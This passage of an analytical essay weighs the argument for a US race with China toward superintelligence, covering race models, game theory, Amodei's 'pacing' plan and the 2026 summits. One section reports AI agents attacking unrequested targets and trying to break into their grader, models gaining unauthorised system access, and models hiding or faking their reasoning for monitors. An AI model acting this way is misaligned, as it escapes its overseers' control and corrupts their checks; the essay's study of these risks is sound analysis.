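Aschenbrenner thinks a two-year lead would allow the United States a six-month delay. The country could also use its lead to move a large share of its compute from making AI more capable to making it safer. With a lead of only two months, he expects it to race ahead "no holds barred" for fear of China's own intelligence explosion, and even a narrow win might be pyrrhic.

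The current lead is much closer to his bad case. Chinese models trail by seven months on average, so a six-month delay would use up nearly all of the lead, compared with a quarter of a two-year lead. The United States would also have to know how large its lead was, and a secret Chinese project could make any estimate wrong.

A lead also only delays a second country from getting the same technology. Even if the United States used its lead to pause and make its system safe, China would still build its own some months later, perhaps with less care. The United States would then have to share its safety methods or use its AI to contain the Chinese one. Among companies, Amodei relies on what he calls a "race to the top", in which a leading company publishes its safety techniques and adopts responsible practices, and competitors copy them to keep up. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe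 AI before others can build unsafe AI, which is close to what the racing argument recommends for countries.

Even so, Anthropic has used a version of the argument about itself. In the autumn of 2026 it responded to a White House accord on AI by saying "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the comment in a list of complaints. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the list and Amodei's reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the comment better but maintained that a race to the top is "hugely more effective" when the company setting the example is at the frontier.

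The argument that a country can use its lead for safety has a gap, because America's lead over China belongs to several companies that compete closely. If one of them paused for six months, another American company would probably overtake it long before a Chinese one did. A company can therefore use the national lead for safety only if its American rivals agree to do the same or the government makes them.

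### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how much safety a lead allows when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

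Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins if *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

The version most like the present contest is the one in which every team knows every other team's capability. Let Δ be the gap in capability between the leader and the second team, and let *s* be the leader's level of precautions. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own precautions to just below *s* − Δ. It would then win and succeed with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. If it holds back, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. It will therefore overtake if

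*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*),

which simplifies to

*s* > Δ / *e*.

If the leader takes more precautions than this, it loses the race. Its level of safety is therefore

*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.3, and would prefer this to the expected payoff of 0.25 from letting the leader win. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

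| Lead (Δ) | Leader's safety at enmity 0.25 | At enmity 0.5 | At enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In this model, Aschenbrenner is right that a bigger lead is safer. Doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety, until safety reaches its maximum. But halving the enmity has the same effect, so a policy that widens the lead can still reduce safety if it makes the rival more hostile. If export controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader's safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.33.

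Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the second team's, so while the United States leads, the relevant enmity is how bad China's leaders think an American victory would be. Talk of American dominance, and of an AI that could disarm any nuclear power, gives them reason to think it would be very bad. Proponents can reply that Beijing already thinks so, in which case enmity can't rise much and a wider lead is the only remedy left. That may be true of the Party, but it fits less well with Liang Wenfeng, who told DeepSeek's investors that he wanted to shrink the gap with America and did not describe an American success as a calamity.

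The number of competitors also matters. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. At an enmity of 0.5, the figures are 42% and 67%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which is one argument for a single national project.

They also found, to their surprise, that knowing more about one another's progress tends to make teams take more risks. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and 67% if everybody knows everything. A team that is far ahead can be careful and still win, but when both teams know the race is close, both are under pressure to take fewer precautions. Secrecy is not a simple remedy, though, because it can prevent the trust an agreement needs.

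In the model, teams choose their precautions once and their capabilities never change, so these percentages are not forecasts. The lead is also measured in units of precaution, so applying the model to a real lead requires guessing how long full precautions would take. If they took a year, a seven-month lead would equal 0.58 units. That would be enough for complete safety at an enmity of 0.5, but it would leave a 42% chance of disaster at an enmity of 1. If they took five years, even Aschenbrenner's two-year lead would give a safety level of 0.4 at the higher enmity.

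The model also assumes that a team that takes every precaution is certain to succeed. For a critic of racing, the main problem is that even such a team might fail.

### Tegmark's objection

Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that a coalition of democracies would gain nothing by racing to build AI that nobody can control. He calls this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides lose as soon as either builds such AI. He thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, and that a Western race would make China race too, with both sides neglecting safety. He means the objection to hold whatever a person's ethics or geopolitical preferences, since even someone who wanted the United States to rule the world would have no use for AI it could not control.

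A small change to the model captures his point. Let *k* be the chance that an AI is controllable even with every precaution, so the winner succeeds with probability *k* × *s*. When the second team compares overtaking with holding back, *k* multiplies both sides and cancels out, so the leader behaves exactly as before. But if *k* is 0.1, a leader with an enormous lead and perfect discipline still has a 90% chance of disaster. The teams build the AI however small *k* is, because the model gives them no option of leaving it unbuilt.

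Tegmark wants governments to require proof that AGI can be controlled before anyone builds it, and developers to work in the meantime on tools that people can control. He thinks each government has a selfish reason to restrain its own companies, because an uncontrollable AI would also destroy the country that built it.

Amodei offers a reply in his November essay, though he doesn't mention Tegmark. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. In his view, the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something seems wrong. He accepts that the risk can never be zero but thinks the right choices can make it very small.

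This is a fair objection to treating *k* as fixed, since research can raise it and a lead gives time for research. But he doesn't estimate how much research it would take, which is what the disagreement is about. His promise to stop if safe AI proved impossible is also hard to rely on. Calvin's list includes Anthropic's decision, in the latest version of its safety policy, to drop its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the exchange, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

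Another reply is that if the United States held back, China would build the uncontrollable system instead, and Americans would suffer the same disaster. Amodei adds that well-built AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. Both points are reasons not to stop alone if the careful builder has a real chance of success. If *k* is close to zero for everybody, building first only brings the disaster forward, and the sensible aim is to stop both countries. American restraint would at least delay a Chinese system to the extent that Chinese labs rely on copying American labs.

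Amodei treats AI as so powerful that a lead in it could outweigh factories, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong. Bauschard asks why the United States should expect to control something that powerful. Premises 1 and 4 are hard to defend together, because an AI strong enough to overcome China's armed forces and all their countermeasures may also be strong enough to overcome its developer's safeguards.

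Proponents can answer that an army is also stronger than the government it obeys, and that an AI could be both powerful and loyal if its training gave it the right aims. That is possible in principle, but developers would have to get the aims right, since they could not rely on overpowering the system if they got them wrong. Tegmark's objection is therefore decisive if alignment is impossible or will take decades, but much weaker if a year or two of hard work would be enough.

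### What developers learned in 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 as acting like a fanatical collective. They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. They also tried to break into the system grading their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that a more capable group with similar aims could cause a catastrophe. In September he thought such a group might be able to take over computers across the internet within six to 12 months.

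His own company, Anthropic, had less severe incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. A configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet, but Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, so the cases are weaker evidence of bad aims.

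They are stronger evidence of poor supervision. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases, which happened in January and came to light only in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This evidence shows that two leading American companies did not always know what their models were doing, even though those models were well short of superintelligence, but it does not show that control is impossible.

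The most careful outside judgement comes from METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. It reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. Anthropic still raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

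In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low in July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

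The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The reason for the "low" rating matters more to the racing argument than the rating itself. If today's models are safe because they are not capable enough to do great harm, that safety will disappear as they improve, and the purpose of a race is to improve them as fast as possible. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limitation in its report, that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. It also acknowledges that models may notice they are being tested more often than the company believes. If a model behaves well because it has noticed a test, that gives no assurance about how it will behave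 afterwards.

METR also examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, since an intelligence explosion would start with such a speedup. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, with redactions "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

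That is reasonable for a company in a race, but it means the public has to take the most important evidence about control on trust, partly because of the race. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence behind those conclusions.

Better access would not settle the question, because the methods are immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" at best. She writes that there is no established way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control, and that when a model does well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether its training merely taught it to pass them. This is a serious problem for the idea of using a lead to pause, because a government that paused for six months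 would need some way to find out whether that had been long enough.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning, or written a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher said that if models became smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and many existing safety methods would then stop working.

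Mills's sources are anonymous, she gives no figure for "many", and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But the sources are close to the work, and they agree with METR that safety depends heavily on what the models cannot yet do. They disagreed about the remedy in much the same way as Tegmark and Amodei. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

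Mills describes a proposal to keep the strongest models inside the companies. This could help with the race, because Chinese labs could no longer train on the models' answers, but it would do little to keep the models under control. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the company's staff would still use the model to build its successor. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

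### Amodei's move to pacing

Amodei has responded to this evidence more fully than any other prominent advocate of an American lead. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he was most emphatic about the danger from dictatorships. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026). He called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", arguing that authoritarian countries would keep going if the democracies slowed down. He thought the democracies could realistically slow down only slightly, and only if chip controls first gave them some time to spare. In June he still presented cooperation mainly as an alliance of like-minded democracies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

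By September he was writing that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He argued that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents might do. He calls his proposal "pacing" and distinguishes it from a halt. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

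The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. In the third, the democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as verification allows.

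He also explained that he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers had little to learn from them. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he wrote, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI can go wrong. He thinks a slowdown that gained even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. This is a good answer to the complaint that pauses waste time, and it implies that a lead is worth more now than when Aschenbrenner wrote.

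In November, Amodei added principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. But he called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

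Some critics doubt that Amodei is the right person to propose this plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that his concern is genuine, but argues that every step of the plan would benefit Anthropic and notes that he was not worried enough to delay its stock market flotation. Karpf also thinks voluntary evaluators would be weak. Supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines, whereas evaluators with desks at Anthropic might soon want better-paid jobs there. Amodei had asked governments to make evaluators compulsory for other companies, and his November proposals would write them into law. This partly meets the objection, but a law would still have to specify who chooses the evaluators and who pays them.

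Amodei's two positions are consistent, because a country that is far enough ahead can slow down and still finish first. Whether the United States is far enough ahead depends on how long a slowdown he wants. Suppose Chinese labs keep improving at their present rate and reach each milestone seven months after American labs are due to. The United States could then delay a given milestone by at most seven months in total and still reach it first. The "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for would let China overtake it, unless the American lead grew or China slowed down as well.

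Anthropic forecast that the United States would have a 12- to 24-month lead in 2028 if it closed China's loopholes. That lead would nearly fill the gap, but using all of it would leave no margin for error. He also expects that dangerous groups of agents could appear before then, between March and September 2027.

The constraint may be looser than this arithmetic suggests, because Chinese labs learn partly from American models. Slower American progress would slow them too, though nobody has measured by how much. The constraint could also be tighter, because Amodei wants to pursue coordination with China while keeping the export controls that Beijing resents, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a more hostile rival leaves the leader less room for caution. The six-week delay that Anthropic announced fits easily within a seven-month lead, but a delay of a year or two would fit only if the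 controls worked much better than they have so far or China agreed to slow down.

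## Why proponents reject a pause or a treaty

A slowdown of a year or two would hurt the United States much less if China slowed down too. Most proponents of racing think China would refuse, or would agree and then cheat. This is premise 5, that no pause or treaty would hold. A government that rejected this premise but accepted all the others could still choose to negotiate.

### Three kinds of slowdown

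The word "pause" covers policies that face different objections. In a unilateral slowdown, only the United States holds back. In a slowdown among democracies, its allies hold back too, as Amodei proposes in the second step of his pacing plan. In a verified agreement, China also holds back, and each side can check on the other.

Many critics of a pause object to a unilateral one. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". As evidence, it cited the roadmap to superintelligence that Alibaba's chief executive had just announced, with more than $53 billion of investment (both quoted in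 Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). This is a good reason for the United States not to stop alone, but it is not an argument against a ban that also applied to Alibaba.

A slowdown among democracies would keep American companies from overtaking one another, which no company can achieve by pausing alone. But it would not stop China, so it could last only as long as the seven-month American lead allowed. A verified agreement that included China would not have this limit, so to establish premise 5, proponents have to show that such an agreement would fail.

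### The breakout argument

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a treaty would become possible only once both governments took AGI seriously enough to fear it. By then, both would also understand that whoever reached superintelligence first could dominate the other, and that either could get there first by secretly restarting its programme. Even a government with no wish to dominate might then cheat, for fear of being permanently left behind.

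Aschenbrenner warns of "breakout", a term from nuclear arms control for a rush to build a weapon before others can react. He adds that treaties have gone badly even on climate, which he considers a much easier problem.

He thinks arms control sometimes works. In the 1980s, he writes, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their nuclear arsenals substantially, but each kept thousands of warheads. A side that secretly built more would still have faced devastating retaliation, so it had little to gain by cheating. Cuts to very low levels are less stable. Hiding 100 extra warheads adds only 2% to an arsenal of 5,000, but if two countries agree to give up all their warheads and one secretly keeps 100, it has a nuclear monopoly.

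Limits are also less stable when technology is changing fast. Aschenbrenner cites research on the arms limits that followed the First World War, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan and others restricted their battleships. He says such limits made the situation more dangerous, and thinks AI would be similar because a country that broke the treaty could gain a huge edge from a secret crash programme.

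The breakout argument relies on the strongest version of premise 1, that a lead of only months is decisive. If such a lead gives only an ordinary military advantage, a country that cheats gains much less, and the treaty looks more like those of the 1980s. Evidence against premise 1 therefore also weakens premise 5.

The argument also depends on when the two countries stop. A treaty is fairly safe if the other side can detect a violation and respond before the violator finishes. Suppose detection and response take 12 months. If both countries stopped 18 months from superintelligence, a cheater would probably fail, but if they stopped three months away, the same monitoring would be useless. Aschenbrenner's claim is mainly about "the early phase around superintelligence", when the least time remains. An earlier stop would be easier to enforce, but researchers would have to learn from less advanced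 models.

### Offering a deal after winning

Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal, rather than a treaty between equals, once it was clear that the United States would "decisively win". The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. His model is nuclear nonproliferation, in which countries received help with peaceful nuclear technology and American military power ultimately backed the rules. He calls it the only path "that's been shown to work".

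Aschenbrenner expects Chinese leaders to accept his offer because they would know they could not win. But they would also have the most reason to attack at that point. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that the plan assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then intimidate Beijing or overthrow its government with acceptable losses. The paper adds that the plan assumes Washington would care about a safety regime once it had won. Aschenbrenner recognizes the danger of a preventive war, and his offer is partly meant to head off "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage.

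The offer would also be hard to believe, because if the United States could overpower China, nobody could hold it to its promise of non-interference. Aschenbrenner thinks the United States should refuse to rely on unenforceable promises, but the offer would require Beijing to rely on one. He could answer that Beijing would have no choice by then, but in that case Chinese leaders who foresaw the offer would have good reason to prevent an American victory.

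The nuclear precedent is weaker than he suggests. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and in 1946 it offered to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when both superpowers had large arsenals, and it mainly restrained other countries. Proponents can reply that Soviet leaders expected to catch up, whereas a country that fell behind in an intelligence explosion might have no hope of doing so.

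### Two games

Game theory clarifies the disagreement about treaties. Suppose each government either races or holds back. In the tables below, the first number in each pair is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China.

Proponents of racing usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
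| **US races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Proponents argue that the United States does better by racing whatever China does. In a simple payoff model, the United States gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back if China holds back, and 1 by racing and 0 by holding back if China races. China faces the same choice, so both countries race and get 1 each, although they would get 10 each if both held back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each side still gains by breaking its promise.

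Changing the value of racing alone from 12 to 2 turns the game into a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China races, the United States should still race. But if China holds back, the United States now does best by holding back too. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. For the United States, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better if

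10*p* > 1 + *p*, or *p* > 1/9.

With these numbers, holding back is the better choice for the United States if it is at least about 11% confident that China will do the same. This conclusion depends heavily on how much a country would gain by racing while its rival held back.

### Which game it is

The numbers in the stag hunt come from *The Manhattan Trap*, in which Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. They accept the proponents' assumptions that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about their survival. They argue that, on these assumptions, a country that raced alone would gain little and might lose everything.

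A country racing to build superintelligence risks a preventive attack by its rival. Katzke and Futerman think it could avoid this risk in only three situations. China might not understand what superintelligence meant, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might hide its project, but the data centres and their power use would be hard to conceal. Or China might expect to win, but that would mean a race too close to leave any margin for safety. Better security would protect the American lead by stopping Chinese spies from stealing research, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

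The remaining dangers would come with winning the race. The rapid progress needed for a decisive advantage would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system. If control worked, the few people in charge of the system could more easily stage a coup.

Katzke and Futerman grant that a government might still have reason to race. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers a Chinese success as bad as losing control, so it takes the 10% risk. By the same arithmetic, an agreement would have to reduce the chance that China builds superintelligence to below 10%, so even imperfect verification could change the decision.

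They are optimistic that governments could verify such an agreement. Citing the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, they say arms control is rare because monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing military secrets. They think limits on AI in general would fail this test because civilian and military systems are nearly indistinguishable. They consider limits on superintelligence more promising because it would need the very largest data centres, which foreign governments can observe from outside, and because no economy depends on it yet. Countries could also keep their training computers away from those that run military AI, so that inspectors would learn less about their armed forces.

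Proponents can reply that some development would eventually get past such a treaty. Katzke and Futerman admit that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make violations harder to detect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which also favours cooperation, predicts that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that the compute used for leading models grows 4.2-fold a year, and that better methods make each unit of compute three times as useful each year. If a treaty froze compute but could not stop the research, five years of progress would take about eleven and a half years. The delay would be valuable, but governments would need a plan for what came after it.

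Proponents can also dispute the numbers in the stag hunt. The United States scores 0 if it holds back while China races, only one point less than if both race. But if premises 1 and 3 are true, holding back alone could mean permanent subjection. If that outcome scored −50, the United States would have to be 86% confident that China would hold back before it was worth doing the same. A small amount of trust is therefore enough only if holding back alone is not much worse than a race between both countries.

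A third reply is that the two governments may have different goals. Katzke and Futerman assume that both mainly want to survive. If the Chinese Communist Party wanted dominance and was confident that it could control its AI, racing alone might be worth 12 to China but only 2 to the United States. China would then race whatever the United States did, and the United States would do best to race too. The stag hunt applies only if both governments care more about security than dominance, or if their fear of losing control outweighs their desire for dominance.

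Roussel and colleagues built a model in which that fear decides the matter. Each country either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs *C*. The essentials are clearest in a simplified case with two evenly matched countries and a winner that takes everything. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory later, which is worth 0.5. A country that races alone is almost certain to win unless catastrophe strikes, so it gets 0.85 − 0.15*C*. It does better to keep pausing if

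0.5 > 0.85 − 0.15*C*, or *C* > 2.3.

The race is a prisoner's dilemma if governments think a catastrophe is less than 2.3 times as bad as victory is good, and a stag hunt above that threshold. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, the threshold would fall to 1.3, because each country would have less to fear from coming second.

Roussel and colleagues' full model includes a case much like the one proponents warn about, in which a leading country pauses for fear of catastrophe and the country behind it races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues think the prospects for a moratorium are limited now but growing, because more people fear losing control of AI. They cite opinion polls and open letters from researchers, but these are weak evidence of what Trump or Xi Jinping believes.

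### A worked comparison

The game tables treat each outcome as certain. A small calculation can compare policies that only change the odds. Let a controlled American victory be worth 1, a Chinese victory 0.2 and loss of control 0. If *w* is the chance that the United States wins when nobody loses control, and *r* is the risk that somebody does, a policy scores

(1 − *r*) × [*w* + 0.2 × (1 − *w*)].

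All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Policy | Chance that the US wins (*w*) | Risk of loss of control (*r*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 90% | 5% | 0.874 |
| Slowing alone | 50% | 3% | 0.582 |
| Slowing alone while China races carelessly | 50% | 20% | 0.480 |
| Slowing under a treaty that holds | 90% | 3% | 0.892 |

Slowing alone scores poorly because it gives up a large chance of victory for a small gain in safety. With the other numbers fixed, racing scores higher unless its risk exceeds about 37%. If China's racing keeps the risk at 20% even when the United States slows down, slowing alone scores 0.48, and racing scores higher until its risk reaches about 48%. So even someone who thought racing very dangerous could consistently reject a unilateral slowdown.

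That conclusion depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be. If it were valued at 0.6, slowing down unilaterally would become better than racing at a risk of about 19%.

A treaty that held would do slightly better than racing. But if China cheated and raced carelessly, the United States would score 0.48, so it would need to be about 96% sure of Chinese compliance before signing. If racing carried a 20% risk, its score would fall to 0.736, and 62% would be enough. Two people with the same view of China can therefore disagree about a treaty because one is more worried about AI.

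### The security dilemma

The calculation assumes that American policy won't affect China's behaviour, but it may. Each side may see the other's precautions as threats, so an American race could cause the Chinese race that was supposed to justify it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that this could happen if the story of an AI race takes hold. It finds less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and little in China's public conduct to suggest that it is racing to superintelligence. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have created almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance.

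Events in 2026 have shown how each side can misread the other. Before the September summit, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each country saw the other as the problem. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American request for AI talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They also expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI, which they thought would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Further controls would confirm their view that the United States is hostile.

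The security dilemma only partly explains China's pursuit of AGI. Chinese companies also have commercial and scientific reasons to pursue it, and Liang Wenfeng would probably want to build it even if Washington never mentioned dominance. American restraint would reassure a government that wants security, but one that wants dominance could take advantage of it. Nobody outside Beijing knows which of these the Chinese government wants more, so proponents can reasonably refuse to rely on restraint alone. Their talk of dominance is harder to justify, because it adds nothing to American capability and may make China more hostile.

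### The reaction to the September proposals

In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also slowed his company's work. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Altman as writing that no amount of "American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Trump responded to Amodei's essay by posting "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" on social media.

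Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump and called a slowdown "an act of painful self-sabotage". He argues that a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, and he thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. Its safeguards include outside inspectors, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a faulty model, but nobody can withdraw a model that others have already downloaded. He adds that China already leads in open models, and that users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months.

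Leavy has identified a real drawback, since rules that exclude open models would leave that market to China. But someone who thinks the race is about market share doesn't need premise 1, and losing market share would not justify much risk of losing control. Leavy's charge that the plan helps China applies mainly to the early steps, because Amodei wants to seek coordination with authoritarian governments later.

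Trump rejected both slowing AI development and working on it with China. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared fears of AI catastrophe to what he calls the climate change hoax. According to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he also said, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." A few days later he again rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

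His point about integration has some merit. Joint research could help the country that is behind catch up, and some safety methods also make models more capable. But two countries can agree to limits, and check that both keep them, without combining their AI programmes. A large lead also makes it easier to slow down, as both Aschenbrenner and Amodei recognise. Trump cites the lead as a reason not to slow down at all, and on that view the United States would never give up any of it for safety.

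### The 2026 talks

Trump and Xi nevertheless agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The talks were to begin before Xi's visit to Washington in September and would be the first on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

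The three-day September summit produced a channel for handling AI incidents and a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, and the White House announced another exchange for November. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

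Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. They still agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

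The next day Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described the most specific result, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not launch major military actions on its own. He added that this had "nothing to do with competition" and that American labs still needed to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The US government had tightened its chip controls three days before the summit. Neither side has explained how the arrangement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

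These talks are weak evidence against premise 5. They show that the two governments can agree on something while competing, and a channel for incidents could help build the trust that a stag hunt requires. But neither government has agreed to limit the training of more powerful models, so neither has accepted a restriction that the other could exploit with a secret programme. A rule about human involvement is also very hard to verify, because an inspector could not tell from examining a weapon whether a person would decide to fire it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A commitment there to disclose the largest training runs, or to let outsiders inspect the data centres that host them, would be the first real test of whether a verified agreement is possible.

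## The plan for a coalition of democracies

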